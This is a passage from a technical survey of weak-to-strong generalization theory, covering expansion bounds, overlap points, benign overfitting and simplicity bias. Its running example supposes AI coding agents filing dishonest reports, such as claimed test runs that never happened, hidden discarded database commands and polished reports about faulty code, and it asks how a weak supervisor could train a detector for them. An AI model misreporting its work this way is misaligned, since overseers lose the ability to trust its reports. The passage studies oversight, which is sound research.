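Expansion from T into G only has to hold for sets of reviews that some classifier of the student's kind would get wrong while being robust on them. So the assumption is about both the data and the student, whereas expansion in co-training was mainly about the data.

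### The bound for unlabeled examples

Let d be the share of labeled examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and let r be the share of T on which the student is not robust. Theorem 4.2 assumes that T expands into G for the student's possible mistakes and into B for its possible correct answers, both with the same c and q. It also requires d + r < c(1 − q − α). Then

student's error on T ≤ [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] × r + max[q, (d − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))]

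The first term accounts for the points where the student isn't robust. The second can't fall below q, because the assumption doesn't apply to groups smaller than q.

The proof is short when the student is robust everywhere (q = 0). Suppose the student is wrong on a share u of the unlabeled negative reviews.

1. These mistakes have neighbors that make up at least a share cu of G. A robust student gives the neighbors the same wrong label. The teacher labeled them correctly, so student and teacher disagree on them.
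2. The student is right on the other 1 − u of the unlabeled reviews. These have neighbors that make up at least a share c(1 − u) of B. The student gives them the right label and the teacher gave them the wrong one, so the two disagree here as well.
3. G makes up 1 − α of the labeled reviews and B makes up α. Adding the disagreements gives

d ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u) = cα + c(1 − 2α)u

Solving for u gives the second term of the theorem. If a robust student is wrong on many unlabeled reviews, it must also contradict the teacher on many reviews the teacher labeled correctly. Training penalizes those contradictions, even though it never uses the unlabeled reviews.

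With c = 1, the bound becomes (d − α) / (1 − 2α), which is the co-training formula. Lang and colleagues show that independent views satisfy their assumptions. They count all reports with the same code as neighbors, even if their logs differ. A student that sees only the code gives all of them the same label, so it is robust everywhere. Independence also means that a given kind of code is equally common among the correctly labeled, wrongly labeled and unlabeled reports with the same true label, so c is 1 and q is 0.

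The new theorem also covers weaker links, where c is below 1. The earlier student disagreed on 26% of examples with a teacher who was wrong on 20%. The bound on that student's error is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10 at c = 1, (0.26 − 0.16)/0.48, or about 0.21, at c = 0.8, and (0.26 − 0.10)/0.30, or about 0.53, at c = 0.5. The theorem therefore guarantees an error below the teacher's 20% only if c is above about 0.81, and an error below the 50% of a coin flip only if c is above 0.52. The student's actual error may be much lower than these upper limits.

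Lang and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that requires neighbors only in G. For a fully robust student with q = 0, this bound is d / (c(1 − α)), which gives 0.325 instead of 0.10 in the example at c = 1. The difference comes from step 2. If unlabeled examples also have enough wrongly labeled neighbors, some of the student's disagreements with the teacher must be corrections, so fewer can be mistakes.

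For the coding agent, the theorem requires the student to be robust as well as to agree with the supervisor's labels. Suppose the supervisor labels only reports whose honesty can be checked from the log, and a student learns to look only at the log. The student almost always agrees with the supervisor, so d is close to zero. But suppose neighbors are reports with the same fault in the code and different logs. The student then calls a report dishonest when a test fails and calls its neighbor honest when no test covers the fault. It isn't robust on the unlabeled dishonest reports, so r is close to one and the theorem guarantees nothing.

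### The bound for wrongly labeled examples

Whether a student corrects its teacher depends on who is right when they disagree. With two possible labels, exactly one of them is. If the student is right on a share a of the teacher's mistakes, it wins αa of the disagreements and loses the other d − αa, so

student's error = α + (d − αa) − αa = α + d − 2αa

In the example, the student is right on 90% of the teacher's mistakes, so its error is 0.2 + 0.26 − 0.36 = 0.10. Without information about a, the best possible upper bound on the student's error is α + d = 0.46.

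Expansion gives the missing lower bound on a, but this time G must expand into B. The reviews that both the teacher and the student get right must have enough neighbors among those the teacher got wrong. A robust student also labels these neighbors correctly, so a is at least c times the share of G that it gets right. Equivalently, if a robust student copies the teacher's mistake on "an incredible burden," it must contradict the teacher's correct label on "a horrible burden."

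Theorem 4.1 turns this into a bound. Let s be the share of the labeled examples on which the student isn't robust. Then

student's error on G and B ≤ [2α/(1 − 2α)] × s + d + α(1 − 1.5c)

This holds if q < ¾(1 − 2α), and if the student disagrees with the teacher or isn't robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the labeled examples. A sharper version, which Lang and colleagues use for their measurements, replaces c with c′ = c / (1 − α + cα). For a fully robust student it gives

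student's error on G and B ≤ [d − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α)

The table applies all three bounds to the example with α = 0.2 and d = 0.26.

| c | Unlabeled examples, Theorem 4.2 | Labeled examples, Theorem 4.1 | Labeled examples, sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Only the sharper version reduces to the co-training formula when c = 1. When c = 0.8, it still gives the student an error rate just below the teacher's 0.2, while Theorem 4.1 does not.

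### Students that can copy the teacher

The final version of the paper adds a result that explains the bag-of-words failure. Lang and colleagues prove that G cannot expand into B if the student's class of classifiers includes one that matches the teacher on every labeled example. That classifier is right on every review in G and wrong on every review in B. If a review in G has a neighbor in B, the classifier labels the two reviews differently, so it isn't robust on the review in G. The reviews on which it is both right and robust therefore have no neighbors in B, so c is zero.

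This seems to exclude large language models, which can fit almost any set of labels. Lang and colleagues note that a more flexible student can affect their bounds in two opposite ways: it may fit the teacher's mistakes more easily, which lowers c, but it may also disagree less with the teacher overall, which lowers d. They also cite earlier evidence that students often fail to match their teachers exactly even when they have the capacity, possibly because training doesn't find the match. For a large model, then, the useful question is which classifiers training actually produces, and this can change with the number of training steps, as it did in the 2023 experiments.

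Real models aren't fully robust either, since almost any text has some paraphrase that changes the model's answer. Most previous theories of this kind still required full robustness. Lang and colleagues extend both theorems to students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. If a student labels a random review and a random paraphrase of it differently 1% of the time, then at most 10% of reviews can have more than 10% of their paraphrases labeled differently. The proof then needs a stronger form of expansion, in which a group's neighborhood remains large after one removes a small fraction of the links, weighted by how common the linked examples are. Otherwise the student's few inconsistencies could fall on exactly the links the proof relies on.

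### How Lang and colleagues measured expansion

Most researchers who make such assumptions never check them. One obstacle is that a finite sample of reviews may contain no two that paraphrase each other, even if the full distribution is well connected. Lang and colleagues therefore generated paraphrases to serve as neighbors.

They started with a review that the rule had mislabeled, such as the one about the incredible burden. A paraphrasing model rewrote it without "incredible" or "horrible" to produce a neighbor in T. GPT-4 then paraphrased a random sentence of the result and inserted the word that makes the rule give the correct label, producing a neighbor in G. They used a classifier trained on correct labels to screen the paraphrases and discarded any whose sentiment seemed to have changed.

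They could then estimate c for a given student. If U is the set of reviews in G that the student gets right, the estimate is

(share of B whose generated neighbor lies in U) / (share of G that lies in U)

The theorems require the smallest such ratio over every classifier the student could have become. Lang and colleagues prove that, given enough data for the complexity of the student's class, the estimated ratio will not be far above the true one for any classifier in it. But finding the smallest ratio is computationally intractable, so they instead trained five students on different random subsets, each with 80% of the labeled training reviews, and took the lowest of the five ratios.

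This procedure can underestimate c for a given student because it generates only one neighbor per review and can miss other links. The lowest c from five similar training runs may also be too high, because those runs may not include the worst case.

### Results for the two labels

The table below shows the SentenceBERT student's results on the reviews that the rule labeled. Disagreement and student error are the worst values from the five runs, and the bound is the sharper one.

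| True label | Teacher's error α | Measured c | Disagreement d | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

On negative reviews, the bound was below the teacher's error, and the student corrected the teacher. The reported worst-case error of 4% can't be quite right, since the average over the same runs was 4.5%, but both are less than half the teacher's error. On positive reviews, the bound was above the teacher's error, and the worst student was slightly less accurate than the teacher. If that student's error and its disagreement with the teacher come from the same run, it corrected 13 or 14 of the teacher's 33 mistakes per 100 reviews and added 15 or 16 of its own.

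Lang and colleagues conclude that their theory can distinguish cases where the student corrects the teacher's mistakes from cases where it doesn't. The evidence for this is weak. A bound of 0.37 doesn't predict failure, because the error could be anywhere from zero to 0.37. The student also didn't fail consistently. Over the five runs, it averaged 69.1% on positive reviews, two points better than the rule, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

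The results on unlabeled reviews are more impressive, given that the rule labeled so few. The worst student was wrong on 16% of the unlabeled negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones, compared with error bounds of 37% and 33%. The bound from an older theory of self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, applies only if the teacher labels at least two thirds of the reviews.

Lang and colleagues omitted the robustness terms from these bounds, so all four values are too low by an unknown amount. The omission probably matters little for the labeled negative reviews. With the measured c, the bound would stay below the teacher's error even if the student were non-robust on a quarter of them. The omission matters a great deal for the unlabeled negative reviews, where the measured expansion into G was only 0.16. The theorem requires d + r to stay below c(1 − α), which is about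 0.14, and d alone is 0.12. If the student is non-robust on more than about 2% of these reviews, the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The test covers one dataset, one rule and one pretrained representation, and Lang and colleagues call it limited in scope. They leave reward modeling, where the 2023 results were weakest, to future work. The measurements also relied on correct labels, both to sort the reviews into G, B and T and to train the classifier that screened the paraphrases. A supervisor who can't judge the hard cases could not repeat these measurements on them.

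### Choosing the neighborhood

The theorems hold for any definition of neighbors, but their conclusions depend on it. Wider neighborhoods link more examples and so tend to raise c. They also make robustness harder, because the student has to give the same label to more examples.

Suppose the supervisor abstains on the reports about discarded database commands. If only reports with the same kind of fault count as neighbors, this group is as isolated as it was in co-training, and no positive c satisfies the definition unless the group is smaller than q. A broader definition of neighbors can connect the group to correctly labeled reports, but then the student must treat a leap-year bug and a discarded command alike, which comes close to assuming it has already learned the hard feature.

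Paraphrases were convenient for film reviews because rewording rarely changes the sentiment. In code, however, a small edit such as changing 29 to 28 in a date parser can turn an honest report into a dishonest one. A student that is robust to all small changes in the text would be wrong about such pairs, so the right neighborhoods for code would have to be based on what the code does.

### Other explanations of the gain

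Expansion is sufficient but not necessary for a student to beat its teacher. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyzes a student that can represent its teacher exactly and fits every weak label in its training set. The teacher is barely better than a coin flip. With too few weak labels the student is no better, but with enough of them its accuracy approaches 100%. In some cases, the same student would fail if it trained directly on the teacher's small set of correct labels.

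Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits wrong labels without much harm to its other predictions. In Wu and Sahai's model, the data have very many random features, and the student's features emphasize the one that determines the label more strongly than the teacher's do. Fitting the teacher's errors mostly changes how the student uses the many unimportant features, each of which has little influence on a new example. However, the teacher's features also include the one that determines the label, and the teacher is wrong because it had too little data. More data would not correct the mistakes of a supervisor who can't read code.

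Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that a student can outperform its teacher even when both are the same kind of linear model and train to completion. This happens only if the number of pseudolabels lies in a middle range. With too few, the student learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. This differs from the other model, where more weak labels help.

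*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies small image-style networks and finds that, with abundant data, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the gain. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), the student is a wider network than the teacher. Under favorable conditions, the student's error scales with the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error quarters the student's.

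In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected gain to its expected disagreement with the teacher, without using neighborhoods. They find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates the average prediction of many possible teachers instead of copying a particular one. Averaging again helps most against errors that vary from teacher to teacher. If every teacher reads only the log, averaging their predictions doesn't remove the errors they share.

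Burns and colleagues suggested that a good representation comes from pretraining, so the weak labels only have to bring out what the model already knows. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on hundreds of checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, but later ones succeeded, and the transition was fairly sharp. The gain over the teacher also correlated with the extent to which the model represented concepts as directions in its activations. In their mathematical model, a student that starts from random weights fails even with correct labels, while one that starts close enough to the right answer improves on its teacher at first and then stops at a limit set by the teacher's systematic errors.

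## How many examples must carry both features?

Expansion requires links between the examples a teacher labels correctly and those it gets wrong, but it doesn't specify how much data is needed to supply them. Shin and colleagues address this by counting overlap points, the examples that carry both features. Oh and colleagues later proved, for a small neural network, when ordinary training on such data teaches the hard feature.

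### The three assumptions

Shin and colleagues assume the following:

- A1: Every example splits into an easy part and a hard part. If an example lacks one of the features, that part is zero.
- A2: The teacher can't use the hard part. Setting it to zero never changes the teacher's label.
- A3: ε₁, the teacher's error rate where the easy feature is present, is much smaller than ε₂, its error rate elsewhere.

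For the coding agent, A2 describes a supervisor who never opens the code.

Under these assumptions, only overlap points have both the hard feature and a label that is usually right. A few wrong labels among them do little harm, since a learner can tolerate some random noise.

### An example with 10,000 points

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 reports. The teacher is right on 95% of the reports where the log is enough to determine the answer, and on half of the rest.

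| Kind of point | Number | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 |
| Overlap | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| Hard-only | 3,500 | 1,750 | 1,750 |

The hard feature occurs in 4,000 reports, and the teacher labels 2,225 of them correctly, or about 56%. Dropping the reports with only the hard feature raises this to 95%, but leaves only 500 reports.

The 500 overlap labels are much better for learning the hard feature than the 4,000 mixed labels, because the hard-only reports in the mixed set add noise but no signal. Under the standard bound for random label noise, discussed earlier with co-training, a label with error rate α is worth (1 − 2α)² of a clean label. By this measure, the mixed labels are worth about 51 clean ones, and the overlap labels about 405.

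The 6,000 easy-only reports don't affect this calculation. Doubling them would lower the overlap density from 5% to about 3%, but the student would still have 500 reports to learn the hard feature from. Density matters when a supervisor can collect only a fixed number of reports and has to decide where to get them.

If the teacher is right on only 30% of the hard-only reports, it gives the correct label to 475 + 1,050 = 1,525 of the 4,000 reports, or about 38%. A student that judges by the code then fits the labels best by calling faulty code honest and sound code dishonest. More data in the same proportions would make this reversal more certain. The set would need about 1,560 overlap reports instead of 500 to outweigh the wrong labels. Dropping the hard-only reports would also work.

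A2 rules out this reversal unless something else misleads the teacher. For example, agents might write their most polished reports about their worst code, and the teacher might trust polished reports. The teacher's mistakes would then correlate with the hard feature even though the teacher never sees it.

A supervisor who believes every report that the log does not contradict causes another problem. If half of the reports in each group are dishonest, this supervisor is also right on 50% of the hard-only reports and still right on 56% of all reports. But the supervisor flags only about 238 of the 2,000 reports with faulty code, or 12%, compared with 56% for one who guesses at random on the hard-only reports. As in the co-training example, plain training would then favor a student that passes everything, and counting errors separately could recover the right rule.

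Taken literally, A1 and A2 imply this one-sided behavior. The easy part of every hard-only point is zero, so a teacher that follows a fixed rule must give all of these points the same label. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, the easy part contains random noise instead, so the labels behave like coin flips.

Hard-only points can be useful if the teacher does somewhat better than chance on them. With the numbers above, keeping them starts to help when the teacher gets about 62% of them right. The rule that only overlap points count is therefore an approximation for teachers whose accuracy on hard-only points is close to 50%.

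### What the theorem says about density

Shin and colleagues' theorem adapts the correction bound of Lang and colleagues to hard-only points. It considers one true label at a time and assumes that the correctly labeled overlap points expand, with parameter c, into the wrongly labeled hard-only points. For a student that mostly agrees with the teacher on overlap points,

student's error on hard-only points ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − d′ − s)

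Here d is the share of hard-only points on which student and teacher disagree, d′ is the share of correctly labeled overlap points on which they disagree, and s is the share of those overlap points on which the student isn't robust.

The proof counts disagreements as before. The student is correct and robust on at least a fraction 1 − d′ − s of the correctly labeled overlap points, and expansion carries those correct answers to the points' hard-only neighbors.

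Suppose the teacher is wrong on half of the hard-only points, the student disagrees with the teacher on half of them, c is 0.8, d′ is 0.05 and the student is fully robust. The bound on the student's error is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.76 = 0.24, about half the teacher's error. If c is 0.4 instead, the bound is 0.62, which is not useful because it is higher than the teacher's error.

Overlap density doesn't appear in the formula. Every term is a share within one group of points, so the bound is the same whether overlap points make up 5% or 50% of the data. Density can matter only indirectly, in that more overlap points may lead training to produce a student that matches the teacher's correct labels on them and treats their neighbors consistently. The theorem assumes such a student and gives no estimate of how many points are needed to train one. Shin and colleagues write that their result largely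 follows from the earlier framework, and they present it as showing that the two accounts are consistent.

The full theorem also requires ε₂ to be at most 0.5 for each true label, so it excludes both the teacher who is right on 30% of hard-only points and the supervisor who passes all the dishonest ones.

A second theorem covers a teacher that abstains on hard-only points. If the student is fully robust and the expansion condition has no exempt groups, the student's error on hard-only points is at most its disagreement with the teacher on overlap points divided by c(1 − ε₁). With 5% disagreement, c = 0.8 and ε₁ = 0.05, the bound is about 7%.

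### Finding overlap points

In real data nobody can observe overlap directly, because examples don't arrive split into easy and hard parts, as Shin (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, acknowledges. Shin and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm:

1. It sorts the examples by the teacher's confidence, finds where the scores change most sharply, and classifies everything below that point as hard-only.
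2. It compares each remaining example with all the hard-only ones and records the highest similarity. Overlap points should score higher than easy-only points because they share the hard feature.
3. It sorts these similarities, finds a second sharp change, and classifies everything above it as overlap.

In their experiments, Shin and colleagues measured the similarity of two examples by the cosine similarity between a neural network's internal representations of them, which they chose after trying several alternatives. They also proved that in a simple Gaussian model, overlap points are more similar to hard-only points on average, and that mistakes become more likely as the data get noisier or have more dimensions.

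The first step works only if the teacher is less confident when the easy feature is missing. A supervisor who confidently passes every report that the log doesn't contradict would seem confident about the database report too, so the algorithm would not recognize it as hard-only.

The estimates can also be unstable. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the algorithm found an average of 4,485 overlap points among 10,000 film reviews, with a standard deviation of 2,621. Across the language datasets, its average estimate of overlap density ranged from 13% for PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with scrambled words, to 77% for Amazon product reviews.

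### Choosing where to get data

A supervisor with several sources of unlabeled data would like to draw from the one with the most overlap, without spending much of the budget on finding it. Shin and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which each choice brings a reward and also information about future rewards. Their algorithm samples every source once and runs the detector on each sample. In each later round it draws from the source with the highest value of

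detected overlap density + √(2 log T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds and n is how often the algorithm has already drawn from that source. The second term favors sources that it has rarely tried. Shin and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from always using the best source shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The formula picks the better source in 21 of 25 rounds when the two sources have overlap densities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the detector is perfect. The resulting data have an overlap density of about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random.

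The tests on language data used sources with these two densities. On Amazon reviews and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, students trained on the selected data did better than those trained on random samples. Shin and colleagues don't expect this result on every dataset. The test was somewhat circular, since they built the two sources with the same detector that the selection algorithm used. In a simulation where they set the true densities of five sources, the algorithm increasingly chose the best one.

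Selecting data this way changes the student's mix of examples but not the teacher's, which may reduce the student's gain over its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a minority group in which the usual background is missing, such as cows photographed in a desert. In its regression model, a student with enough pseudolabels always beats its teacher if the minority makes up the same share of the student's and teacher's training data. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares, and it can disappear even with unlimited pseudolabels. The paper doesn't group data into overlap and non-overlap points, so its results don't show that selecting for overlap hurts the student, but they are a reason to test whether it does.

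### The overlap experiments

For the language experiments, Shin and colleagues used 19 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. They trained Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger student model, Llama 3 8B, on those labels by linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to the model's internal representations and leaves the model unchanged.

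They then trained students on mixtures of detected overlap and non-overlap points, from 0% to 100% overlap. Accuracy generally rose with the overlap share. They describe three regimes:

- With low overlap, the student does worse than its teacher.
- With medium overlap, it does about as well or slightly better.
- With high overlap, it approaches a student trained on correct labels.

The regimes are hard to use as a test of the theory. Shin and colleagues attribute the low regime to too few overlap points or to a noisy detector, so a dataset where the student fails doesn't count against the theory. Datasets with few overlap points also had small training mixtures. For PAWS, each mixture had only about 660 examples, although the teacher had labeled 5,000. Some failures may therefore come from too little training data overall rather than too few overlap points.

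Even the rise in accuracy may come from more accurate labels rather than from the overlap itself. In 15 of the 19 datasets, most of the non-overlap points were hard-only, which the detector defines by the teacher's low confidence. In a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the share was 90%. Moving from 0% to 100% overlap in these datasets therefore mostly replaces the teacher's low-confidence labels with high-confidence ones, which may be more accurate. Separating the two explanations would require comparing overlap points with easy-only points whose labels are equally accurate.

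Shin and colleagues make such a comparison in simulations, where they know which features each point carries. Each example has 20 easy and 20 hard dimensions. The teacher and student are both logistic regressions, but the hard dimensions are set to zero for the teacher. When they trained the student on overlap points and gradually added more, most of its gain over the teacher came on hard-only test points. Adding easy-only training points didn't improve the student's performance on hard-only test points, even though the teacher labels easy-only points well. Training on hard-only points also failed, because their labels were too noisy.

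They also simulated mistakes by the detector. Mixing hard-only points into the overlap set made each additional overlap point much less useful, as the 10,000-point example would suggest. Mixing in easy-only points did little harm at first, but performance fell sharply once they reached 30% of the set, because the student came to rely on the easy feature. Counting overlap points doesn't account for this competition between features.

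The second set of real-data experiments used weak supervision, where a statistical model called Snorkel combines the votes of several imperfect rules into one label. On many of the nine datasets, the student began to outperform this teacher as the overlap share rose. When Shin and colleagues replaced the student, a four-layer neural network, with XGBoost, which builds decision trees, the trend was noisier but still visible. Overlap points found with a neural network also helped XGBoost, which is some evidence that the detector identifies a property of the data rather than a quirk of one model.

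### A proof for a small neural network

Shin and colleagues' theorem starts with a trained student, while Oh and colleagues follow the student through training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its error.

Each of their examples has three patches in random order, like pieces of a picture. One patch contains only noise, and the other two contain signals that depend on the label. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. Easy-only examples have two easy signals, hard-only examples have two hard ones, and overlap points have one of each.

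The hard signal is hard because, for a given label, it is equally likely to be the vector ν or its opposite, −ν. The teacher is a linear network, so any weight that helps it recognize ν hurts it equally on −ν, and it is right on exactly half of the hard-only examples. The student has a hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs. Some of these units can respond to ν and others to −ν, so a student that classifies every example correctly exists, but training on the teacher's labels may not find it.

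Oh and colleagues prove that it can, but they assume that the share of overlap points, p, is at least a large constant times the share of hard-only points. In the 10,000-point example, hard-only points are seven times as common as overlap points, so the proof doesn't cover it. Their simulation succeeded with equal shares of the two, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

When data are scarce, the student memorizes the noise in each training example and ends up fitting every label, right or wrong. Whether it still does well on new examples depends on

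n × p² × |ν|⁴ / (σ⁴ × D)

where n is the number of pseudolabels, |ν| is the strength of the hard signal, σ is the noise level and D is the number of dimensions in a patch. If this quantity is above a certain constant, the student's error is close to zero, which is a case of benign overfitting. If it is below another constant, the student is wrong on at least 12% of hard-only examples, and Oh and colleagues call this harmful overfitting.

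Because p is squared, this requirement is stricter than Shin and colleagues'. If the overlap share falls by half, the student needs four times as many pseudolabels, and therefore twice as many overlap points. A fixed number of overlap points helps less in a larger training set because the student also memorizes noise from the other examples.

The abundant regime begins when n × p, the number of overlap points, exceeds a threshold that depends on the strength of the hard signal and the noise. In this regime, only the number of overlap points matters, as Shin and colleagues proposed. Signals recur across examples while noise doesn't, so with enough data the student learns the signals before memorizing much noise.

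### When to stop training

Oh and colleagues prove that, in the abundant regime, the student reaches an early point in training where it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabeled. At that point, its error on new examples is close to zero, but its training error is still substantial because it disagrees with all of the teacher's mistakes.

Continued training can undo this. Gradient descent responds more strongly to examples that the student fits badly. Once the student assigns odds of 20 to 1 to the true label, a wrongly labeled example changes its weights about 20 times as much as a correctly labeled one. The wrong labels on hard-only examples can then outweigh the correct labels on overlap points, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signal. Oh and colleagues saw this decline in simulations but did not prove that it must happen.

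In those simulations, 40% of the examples were easy-only, 30% overlap and 30% hard-only. The teacher reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly what we would expect if it guessed on the hard-only examples. With 75 pseudolabels, the student fitted them all and did about as well as the teacher on new examples. With 2,000, it ended up clearly better than the teacher. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early on and then got worse.

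They also tried a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each example showed two digits, both even or both odd, and the task was to tell which. They made the digits 4 to 9 hard signals by dimming them to 2% of their brightness, and surrounded each digit with noise. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs.

| Pseudolabels | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
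| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain appears and then shrinks, as the theory suggests for a student that trains for a fixed, long time. But the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 percentage points between runs, so the pattern is tentative.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that early stopping also produces the gain in a simpler model. Their student and teacher both combine fixed random features, and the student has more of them. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of models with fixed features, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. Oh and colleagues' student does better than this limit allows because it learns new features during training. This difference matters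 because a supervisor who can't read code will always make some mistakes.

As with co-training, choosing when to stop requires correct labels that the supervisor doesn't have, because the training error keeps falling while the student unlearns the hard feature.

### How pretraining changes the count

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, while a language model has already learned a lot about code before it is trained on the supervisor's labels. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, criticize the earlier proof for this and for using a network unlike a language model. In their model of reward learning, pretraining has narrowed the search for the relevant feature to a small set of s dimensions. The number of examples the student needs then grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. If s is 100, that is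 on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. However, their teacher has nearly learned the relevant feature, so the result doesn't cover features the teacher can't use.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student that needs no overlap points because it already has the hard feature from pretraining. The teacher's labels teach it only the easy, task-specific part, and it retains the hard part during training. The proof covers a single step of gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether this knowledge would survive longer training on the teacher's mistakes. For the coding agent, the comparable case would be a model that already treats a mismatch between report and code as dishonest. The required number of overlap points thus depends heavily on what the student knew beforehand, which none of this theoretical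 work has measured in a real language model.

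## Why would the student learn the hard feature at all?

Overlap points let a student learn the hard feature but don't force it to, just as nothing forced the bag-of-words student to use anything beyond two words. Whether a student learns the hard feature depends on how training works and what the student had already learned.

### Three rules for the same labels

Suppose the supervisor calls a report dishonest after noticing a conflict with the log, and believes it otherwise. A student that trains on these labels could end up with any of three rules:

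- The log rule calls a report dishonest if the log conflicts with it.
- The code rule calls a report dishonest if the code conflicts with it.
- The supervisor rule predicts what the supervisor would say.

The log rule and the supervisor rule differ because people don't read every line of a log. The table applies all three rules to the four sample reports and to two further cases.

| Report | Truth | Log rule | Code rule | Supervisor rule |
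|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: leap-year claim, two failed tests, faulty parser | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Easy-only: claims two test runs, log has one | Dishonest | Dishonest | Honest | Dishonest |
| Hard-only: discarded database commands | Dishonest | Honest | Dishonest | Honest |
| Neither: claims to have read documentation | Dishonest | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Faulty code, failed test on a page that the supervisor skips | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | Honest |
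| Sound code, but a test failed at random | Honest | Dishonest | Honest | Dishonest |

The last column is also the list of training labels. All the rules fit the overlap reports equally well. Easy-only reports are evidence against the code rule, but a student could combine the log and the code, calling a report dishonest if either conflicts with it. A supervisor should hope the student learns this combined rule. It fits the labels on overlap and easy-only reports perfectly, but so do the log rule and the supervisor rule. If the supervisor abstains whenever the log seems to have no evidence, all three still fit the labels equally well.

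If the supervisor labels everything, the labels on hard-only reports favor the two rules that ignore the code, and the label on the report with the skipped page favors the supervisor rule over all the others. Only a correct label on a hard-only report would favor reading the code, and the supervisor can't provide one.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the labels and neglect the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this tendency is, using images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photo in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so every image was an overlap point. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images perfectly.

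Shah and colleagues tested which half of each image the networks used by replacing one half with the same half of another image, chosen at random. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits but did not change when they replaced the photos. The photos were not too hard to learn, since one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In artificial data, networks ignored 249 complex features in favor of one simple one, even when the simple feature was less reliable. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple feature gave the right answer for 95% of examples, while several complex features gave it for all of them. Networks of six sizes relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. When trained without the simple feature, the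 same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. A few misleading test logs might therefore not be enough to get a student to use the code, but hiding the log might be.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network with one simple and one complex feature. The weights on the simple feature grow, while those on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) gave a general definition of the bias, which the earlier work lacked, and showed that networks with one hidden layer have this bias.

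The replacement test would also work on a student that judges reports. Someone could take an overlap report about a faulty parser and replace its log with one in which every test passes. A student that still answers "dishonest" must be using the code. The supervisor can label the original report, so the replacement test needs no correct labels on hard-only reports. But it covers only the kinds of fault that software tests sometimes catch, so it wouldn't show how the student treats discarded database commands.

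### Gradient starvation

One explanation for the bias is that a network stops learning from an example once it classifies that example confidently. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They found that the most frequent features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative.

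A small calculation shows the effect. Take the earlier set of 10,000 reports, and suppose the supervisor abstains on the hard-only ones and labels the others correctly. That leaves 6,000 easy-only and 500 overlap reports. The student gives weight a to the log and weight b to the code, both starting at zero. Its score for the right label is a on easy-only reports, a + b on overlap reports and b on hard-only reports. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a score of z means a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in the right label. Let g(z) be the remaining doubt, 1/(1 + eᶻ). Gradient descent then increases the weights at these rates:

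growth of a = 6,000 × g(a) + 500 × g(a + b)

growth of b = 500 × g(a + b)

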